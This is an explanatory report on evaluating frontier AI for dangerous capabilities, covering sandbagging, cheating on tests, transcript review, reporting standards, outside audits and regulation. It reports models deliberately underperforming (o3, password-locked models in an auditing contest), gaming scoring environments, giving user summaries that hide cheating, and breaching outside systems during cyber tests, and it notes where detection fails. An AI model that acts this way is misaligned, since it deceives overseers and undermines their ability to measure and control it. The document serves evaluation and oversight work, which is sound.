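Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It lowers a capability score and can cause a false negative, so it is the most harmful of these failures for early warning. A model might sandbag because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would be penalised.

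Testers can try to provoke sandbagging by giving a model an incentive to answer incorrectly. When Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's accuracy did not drop. This is reassuring about that incentive, but the model might respond to others. In a different Apollo sandbagging test, the model completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, so its behaviour there is hard to interpret.

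*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that tested how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. A "red team" prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. The password let the researchers confirm that the abilities were still there. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

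A "blue team" of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for release. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but lost confidence in its earlier, correct judgement that Oak was sandbagging. It finished with two correct answers out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

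| Method | What it caught | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Little of use | Missed Cedar and made honest models look suspicious |
| Trying different prompts | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points | Gave unreliable results on other models |
| Inspecting activations | Signs of deception in one sandbagger on many tests | Gave false alarms on double negatives |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers | Raised some honest models' scores too |
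| Training on other tests, or against refusals | Nothing reliably | Failed to restore the hidden performance |

Some of these findings come from analysis after the contest, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. For example, the blue team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak if it had done so.

Training on a correct answer worked better for removing sandbagging than for proving that it had occurred. For an alert, removing it is usually enough. Suppose the model in the break-in case solves 12 of the 50 tasks, then 26 after the developer trains it on one expert solution to a similar intrusion. The developer may not know whether the model was sandbagging or learned from the solution how to approach such tasks. Either way, the model can do more than the first score suggested, so the developer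 should compare 26 with the alert threshold. The expert solution should come from outside the 50 tasks but involve the same kind of work. A standard could require this training, but outside evaluators could do it only if the developer let them train the model.

The contest provides limited evidence about sandbagging that arises without deliberate training. The red team trained its models to sandbag, which resembles the work of a dishonest developer more than an accident. Models that reason about whether to underperform might reveal this in their reasoning text, or might resist training that a password-controlled model does not resist. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and there was only one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate. All the tests had clear correct answers, but correct examples to train on will be harder to find for dangerous tasks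 that few experts can complete.

### Scoring without doing the task

METR defines cheating in its tests as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, a model might look up the answer online or alter the program that scores its work. Counting these runs as successes may overstate the ability evaluators meant to measure, but counting them as failures may understate that ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work without it.

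The choice made a very large difference when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had found in any other public model with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
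| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour figure is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

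METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This is a sensible judgement, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which an early-warning test should be able to detect.

If these were horizons for network intrusions, all three estimates would be above the 8.4-hour alert threshold in the break-in case, but they would require very different responses. If the horizon were 11.3 hours and doubled every four months, the developer would have about seven months before the model reached the forty-hour danger level, whereas a model with a 71-hour horizon would already be past it.

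How a developer scores cheating can also determine whether the alert goes off. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 50 practice break-ins without cheating, cheats on 8 and fails 30. Its score is 24% if cheating counts as failure, 29% if the developer leaves those tasks out and 40% if cheating counts as success. Under the developer's upper-bound rule, the first method produces no alert and the other two do, so a developer that can choose the method after seeing the results can avoid having to act.

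A standard should therefore define cheating and fix the scoring rule before the test. If a model cheats, evaluators should ideally close the loophole and run the task again. If there is no time for that, they should count the task as a possible success when deciding whether to raise an alert, because the run gives no evidence that the model is incapable. This will cause some false alarms. METR's usual rule is stable for comparing models over time, but a model that cheats more than its predecessor can appear to have improved less than it has. Reporting the cheating rate and all three scores would show readers how much the results depend on the rule.

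Cheating rates also depend on the test. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples in its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect the rate. The instructions should therefore make clear what is allowed, such as whether the model may search the internet for a published solution.

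### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can catch many of these problems by reading the transcripts, which is called log analysis. A useful record contains the instructions and tools the model received, its reasoning and actions, and how the software scored the run. Kirgis and colleagues point out that evaluators need the full instructions as well as the actions to classify a run as cheating, because looking up an answer may break the rules of one test but be part of the task in another.

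Reading transcripts can reveal that a score is too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined transcripts from the airline tasks in τ-bench and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had nearly halved the agents' measured ability to solve a task five times in a row.

A large evaluation produces too much text for people to read, so evaluators use language models as scanners. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that people still read a selection, particularly failed and unusual runs, and check the scanner's decisions against human labels on a representative sample. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, used a scanner to give each of its 1,300 agent runs a suspicion score. Scores ranged from 0 for honest work to 0.85 or more for a final submission that deliberately bypassed the scoring software. A score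 of about 0.3 marked the first action that looked like preparation for cheating, so reviewers can distinguish a model that considered a shortcut from one that submitted it.

Evaluators can also trace where an answer came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that checks whether each correct value came from a program the agent ran, material it had read, or text it typed in directly. A value with no clear origin goes to review and does not by itself count as cheating. In a network intrusion test, the equivalent would be to check that the model got the hidden text through the system it was supposed to break into.

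Scanners make mistakes, and the consequences depend on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 120 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 108 of them and 44 honest runs, so about 71% of its flags are correct. If only 10 runs involve cheating, it flags 9 of them and about 50 honest runs, and only 15% of its flags are correct. With a known catch rate s and false-flag rate f, evaluators can estimate the true cheating rate from the share of runs flagged, q:

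(q − f) / (s − f).

In the example with 120 cheating runs, the scanner flags 15.2% of all runs, and the formula corrects this to the true rate of 12%. For rare and dangerous behaviour, finding every case matters more than estimating the rate. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on avoiding misses here, since people can easily check a small number of flags by hand.

The usefulness of a transcript also depends on how much of it evaluators can see. The UK AI Security Institute found that scanners that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning text remained effective at spotting unwanted actions, while scanners that saw only its actions were much less reliable. The model's summaries for users often played down or omitted cheating, even when its reasoning text described the strategy as cheating. Evaluators who receive only final answers or shortened reasoning may therefore miss behaviour that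 the full record would show.

Even full transcripts did not expose Cedar in the auditing contest, because its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. A transcript review that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against crude cheating but only weak evidence against sandbagging. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from the British and American government testing institutes, also notes that the field still lacks a standardised approach.

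### When a test reaches real systems

A model that looks for ways around a task can also affect computers outside the test. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. The task was impossible as set. Checking beforehand that every task can be solved may therefore make a test safer as well as more accurate.

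Other tests in 2026 had more serious effects, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

Halting unsafe tests was reasonable, but it meant losing information about cyber abilities while the halt lasted. If a one-month halt delays the next quarterly test in the break-in case, a model that narrowly missed the alert last time could reach the danger level only one month after the alert goes off. To keep the full two months for its response, the developer would have had to set the alert at 7.1 hours instead of 8.4. A halt takes away less warning time if training slows as well, and Anthropic did pause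 some of its higher-risk training.

The International Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the test needs it, and isolating the test environment carefully. For cyber tests, a standard could also require evaluators to try to reach outside systems from the test environment before they put a model in it, and to name someone who can stop a run immediately. A developer should keep a set of tests that need no network connection, so that it still gets some warning while it repairs the tests that do.

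## Reporting results and having them checked independently

Suppose the developer in the break-in case tests a new model and reports only that it solved 12 of the 50 practice intrusions, too few to raise the alert. Readers can't tell how close the model is to being dangerous, because the developer may have capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, left the safeguards on, or dropped the runs in which the model cheated. A fuller report would include these details, but parts of it might help an attacker. The developer could also get the details wrong or lie about them, so someone outside the company has to check them.

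### What a reader needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. The last column of the table applies the groups to the break-in case.

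| Group | What the developer reports | In the break-in case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat, the results that would indicate or rule out danger, and a sample task | An untrained criminal; 14 or more solved tasks raise the alert; one intrusion with sensitive parts removed |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of tasks, and the marking method | Fifty intrusions, the software that marks them, and the rule for cheating |
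| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques for drawing out ability | The version planned for release, safeguards off, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | 24%, with an upper bound of 36%, from one run per task; the score with a smaller budget |
| Baseline | How people did on the test and who they were, or why a comparison makes no sense | Experts' times, and the success rate of untrained people with a search engine |
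| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements | Why 12 is not an alert, when a later model might reach 14, and whether any reviewer objected |

The interpretation group is particularly useful for early warning. A forecast gives governments some idea of how long they have to prepare, and readers can later compare it with what happened. The time reviewers had before release also affects how much weight their conclusion deserves. If they received the results two days before a launch, they probably had no time to rerun a surprising test.

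STREAM covers how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every criterion with a poor test, such as a quiz on the history of computer viruses, as long as it described the test fully. Readers could then at least see that the test was poor.

### What developers have reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

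All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. As a result, no single report let readers judge both whether one model was better than another and whether either was better than a virologist.

The versions of the test also differed. OpenAI asked o3 to choose one correct answer from several options, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been saturated, so OpenAI's report showed no progress between the two models, while the harder format showed a gain of nine percentage points. SecureBio had not yet published its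 recommendation, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide differences between models. It gave such an explanation for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

Comparisons between models and people need the same care. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. As they disclose, however, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so these scores cannot show whether the model was better than the virologists.

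All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or just recall. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine the results into an overall judgement.

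The comparison has limits. Its three authors also helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before STREAM existed. Scoring involved judgement, although two people independently scored most of the tests and the companies could object to the results. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other companies were probably doing worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

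A much larger survey suggests that the gaps have not closed. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The limit on how much text the model could produce was missing in 95.6% of cases. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outside group had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developer had recorded none.

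For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs in the database, only one party had reported a score. The database also contained 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than Ghosh and colleagues' warning threshold of 5%.

The database covers benchmarks of all kinds, so these figures don't specifically measure tests for dangerous abilities. It also draws partly on automatically collected leaderboards, so a setting that is missing from it may appear in the original report. The 5% warning level doesn't account for chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second laboratory that got 88% would not necessarily have found anything different.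 Without the intervals and settings, readers can't tell whether two results really disagree or differ only by chance.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Developers have two good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone repeat the process, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. They also have a commercial reason, since their methods may be valuable to competitors.

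The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests by who should see it.

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation techniques |
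| The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test data |

The result can move an item to another tier. If evaluators find a weakness that people could exploit, they might withhold even the name of the model. They could share the weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

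The tiers conflict with STREAM on how much developers should publish about elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe it in enough detail for readers to judge whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's abilities. The Forum would share the details only with trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many of the experts it consulted favoured publication. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish how many hours they spent on elicitation or the general techniques they used.

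For the break-in case, this compromise works fairly well. The token budget, the number of attempts and the hours of tuning would help readers interpret a low score without helping an attacker much. The prompts and scaffolding are more sensitive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement is useful only if it is specific. Saying that the body judged the prompts to have drawn out the model's ability well is much stronger than saying that it received them.

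Some of the Forum's experts argue that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. This makes sense for early warning because a claim of inability could be a false negative, and describing a failed attack is usually less hazardous than describing a successful one. However, readers may infer from a sudden lack of detail that the developer has found a dangerous ability.

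ISED advises evaluators to keep part of each dataset private to protect tests from contamination. Experts still disagree about how much to withhold. ISED argues that the share must be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Publishing a single sample question carries far less risk, so fear of contamination is a weak reason to publish none. In the break-in case, the developer could publish one intrusion that it no longer uses and ask a government institute to hold some of the others.

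ISED also wants evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. This includes developers that report their own results, but their conflict is obvious, and disclosing it does little to resolve it.

### What outside evaluators can see

Even a complete report depends on the honesty and competence of the people who wrote it. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The Frontier Model Forum says outside evaluators can confirm a developer's results, try different methods, and bring expertise the developer lacks. Developers accept at least part of this argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

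Outsiders' findings depend on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read its output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
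| AL2 | Also see some internal values and train it on their own data | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings in full | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

AL1 can be more useful than it sounds, because the developer can provide a version of the model without safety training, switch off the filters and show the model's reasoning text. With this access, evaluators in the break-in case could rerun all fifty intrusions and check whether refusals had lowered the score.

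Evaluators with less than AL2 access could do little about a model that was underperforming on purpose, because the best remedy in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing contest, training on a correct answer, requires at least AL2. AL2 can also include the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. If a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%, the evaluator can read its chance of success directly instead of estimating it from dozens of runs. These probabilities help much less with an intrusion that takes thousands of steps.

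Giving evaluators deeper access creates security risks. Someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, or having evaluators work on site. Other industries use similar methods, but some of the newer privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

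For independent evaluators, information matters as well as access to the model. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take the company's word for it. If METR had seen the internal results and methods, it could have looked for contradictions itself.

Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Under the European Union's code of practice, they should have at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had one week. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they can't build new tests or repeat failed ones.

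A longer review also has drawbacks for early warning. The model may change during those weeks, and the findings would then describe a version that nobody will use. Waiting for the review before acting also uses up lead time. In the break-in case, adding about a month to the two-month response would lower the alert threshold from 8.4 hours to about 7. The developer should therefore start preparing its safeguards as soon as its own test raises the alert, while the outside review proceeds. If its own test raises no alert, the developer should complete the outside review before release, because the review may catch a false negative.

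### How much confidence a check can support

A developer can truthfully say that outsiders have reviewed its model whether they spent a week prompting it or a year in its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. AALs describe how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company, including its records and decisions as well as its models, whereas the access levels above describe what evaluators can see. The cost estimates in the table are very rough.

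| Level | Typical length | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
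| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In the break-in case, an auditor at AAL-1 would run its own intrusion tests for a few weeks and largely trust what the company told it. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging and check that the audited model is the one the company has released. This last check would reveal whether the developer had tested an older version. The auditor would also interview staff and read records of decisions to find out whether an alert had reached someone who could delay the release.

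When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-1 was the best existing practice. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, but only with substantial investment. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have relevant experience but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

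Even a good audit goes out of date. The paper also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when any of them no longer holds. For example, a finding about the first version of Claude Mythos Preview should not have carried over to the later version.

### Independence and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test a model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may worry that the developer will deny it access to the next model.

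The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has tried to set common terms with a standard called AEF-1, which Charnock and colleagues describe as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce were early adopters. Under AEF-1, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording can apply to almost any test, but a developer and an evaluator could disagree about what is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, and their own levels of access could help fill that gap.

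Since then, the debate has moved from testing individual models to embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to a developer's internal models, records and staff. The heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. In the White House accord later that month, six companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories welcomed the calls but argued that embedding would be credible only under five conditions:

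- **Independence:** Evaluators control what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints:** Each company embeds more than one organisation, and evaluators can say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Openness:** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
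- **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators keep their funding, and the company does not sue them, if they reach unflattering conclusions by reasonable methods.
- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties.

The condition on openness is probably the hardest to enforce, because nearly any internal record could contain something that a company considers critical to its security or intellectual property. Working inside Anthropic allowed METR to establish the company's faster progress, which outsiders could not have done from released models. But Anthropic removed so much of the evidence that outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Some of the removals may have been justified, and readers would have a better idea of how many were if the company had to give a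 reason for each one and a date for reviewing it.

The ban on payments that depend on findings is also limited, because a company could pay a fixed fee and still choose a friendlier evaluator the following year. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter for AAL-3, requiring that the money come from someone other than the audited company. For lower levels, it recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, avoid depending on a few clients, and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry.

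Many of the letter's signatories lead or work for organisations that could do this work, so they have a stake in how companies arrange it. They describe embedding evaluators as an addition to public reporting and wider access for other researchers. Those other checks matter because an evaluator that spends months alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions.

### Why access is not evidence

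The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against treating an evaluator's presence as proof of safety. The blue team in the auditing contest had deep access to the models and still misjudged most of them. Better access also would not have settled how METR should count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford University, added that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, introduces more sources of variation. An embedded evaluator may therefore be less sure how to interpret what they see, even with more to examine.

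Readers should therefore judge a review by the claims it supports. Access still matters, because evaluators can't gather some kinds of evidence, such as a model's full reasoning text, without it. In the break-in case, readers learn almost nothing from the statement "an independent evaluator spent three months with us." If the statement is instead "an independent evaluator reran all fifty intrusions with twice the token budget, and the model solved 13," they can compare the result with the threshold.

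### Money and capacity

Outsiders still run only a minority of the evaluations that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations that the study could map, leaving about 166 run by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

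The same few outside groups appear in several developers' documents, and a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government funders support them. Some evaluators receive money from the developers they help assess. The study counts only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some work and financial ties.

When developers rely on a few evaluators, those evaluators gain experience and can compare models from different companies using the same methods. But a flaw in one evaluator's test may affect the results for every developer that uses that evaluator. An evaluator with only a few funders could also lose much of its budget if one funder changed its priorities.

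The letter's conditions would require much more evaluation capacity. If six companies each wanted separate AAL-2 reviews for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, evaluators would have to carry out 18 reviews, costing at least $18 million by the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Large developers could probably afford this more easily than evaluators could find the staff, since each review takes months and needs specialists. A shared fund could collect fees from all developers and assign evaluators to them, so that no company chose or paid its own. The fund would not create more specialists, so developers and governments would still have to decide which models need the deepest checks.

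An easier improvement would be for developers to adopt the existing reporting criteria. If they published their test settings, uncertainty estimates and sample tasks, outside evaluators would spend less time working out how a company ran its tests and could concentrate on what it might have missed.

### Whether developers act on the findings

An outside warning is useful only if someone responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how often developers respond publicly. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 1,120 separate findings in these reports and classifies 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety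 frameworks.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the study looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

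Developers did not necessarily ignore the warnings counted in the 86% figure. A company may fix a problem without crediting the evaluator, or regard the finding as mistaken. It may also keep quiet for safety reasons, since under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers specific weaknesses should remain private until they are fixed. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 57% of the total. The study does not show whether the true response rate is closer to 14% or to 100%.

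That uncertainty is a problem for governments that rely on outside testing, because they can't tell from public records whether a warning led to any action. Even a documented response may not have worked, and checking whether it did requires testing the model again. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes.

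Developers could adopt a simple version of this process without revealing how to exploit a weakness. In the break-in case, suppose the developer reported that the model solved 12 intrusions, and an outside evaluator then finds that it solves 26 with a larger token budget. The developer could have agreed beforehand to reply within two weeks, state publicly whether it accepts the result and has raised the alert, and let the evaluator test the new safeguards before release. The public record would need to include only the dates, the decision and the outcome of the second test.

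## How governments and standards bodies set evaluation rules

A developer that promises to answer outside evaluators within two weeks can drop the promise when an answer would be awkward. Rules written by someone else are harder to drop, though many of the evaluation rules from governments and standards bodies are voluntary. The table shows the status of these rules in December 2026.

| Rule | Who writes it and how it is adopted | What it asks of an evaluation | How binding it is | Position in December 2026 |
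|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | The American standards agency, after public comment | A stated aim, a suitable benchmark, careful running and qualified claims | Voluntary | Apparently still a draft |
| ISO/IEC standard on AI testing | An international committee, by vote of national bodies | Shared terms and a general process, if it follows NIST's proposal | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | NIST outlined its proposal in 2025 |
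| CEN-CENELEC standards | European standards bodies, by vote, at the European Commission's request | Ways to meet the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI | Voluntary, but can give a presumption of legal compliance | Target for the main texts was the end of 2026 |
| International Network guidance | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU, by agreement | Sound selection, elicitation and record-keeping in automated tests | Voluntary | Published in July 2026 |
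| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU lawmakers wrote the Act; independent experts drafted the code, which companies may sign | Validity, reproducibility and strong elicitation | The Act is law; the code is one way to comply | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August |
| Executive Order 14409 | The US president; security agencies write the classified tests | Government access to some models for up to 30 days | Voluntary for developers | Issued in June; the threshold is secret |
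| California's SB 53 | The state legislature | A published framework with thresholds and risk assessments | Law | In force since 1 January |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature | A similar published framework | Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules specifies how many practice intrusions should cause the developer in the break-in case to raise its alert. Only the executive order involves a government threshold for a dangerous ability, and the developer can't read it.

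### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. The draft drew on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American developers.

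The draft has three parts. In the first, evaluators define their objective and select a benchmark that meets it. In the second, they design the procedure, write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. The third covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and limiting claims to what the results support. (A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, goes further into the statistics.)

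In the break-in case, the developer would first write down that it wants to know whether the model can find a route through a company's network. It would then reject CVE-Bench, which mostly measures getting in. After the test, it would report 12 solved tasks out of 50 as a score of 24% with a margin of error, and would not claim that the model cannot break into networks. The draft would not help it decide whether 12 solved tasks should have raised the alert.

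Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft focuses on accuracy. They want NIST to add four aims: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the task, a model's ability to predict its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. They also want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

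Repeated runs are probably the most important of these additions for early warning, because a developer that runs each intrusion only once has little idea whether a failed task was bad luck.

The Princeton researchers also want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a condition for a meaningful safety evaluation, while the draft lists it as an emerging practice. When they analyzed a customer-service test, they found from the transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. The developer in the break-in case would have to share transcripts of successful intrusions confidentially.

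A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), wants NIST to call explicitly for tests of discrimination and to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes trying the draft on a test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. NFHA concluded that the most consequential decision was what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation could still miss the harm if evaluators measured the wrong thing.

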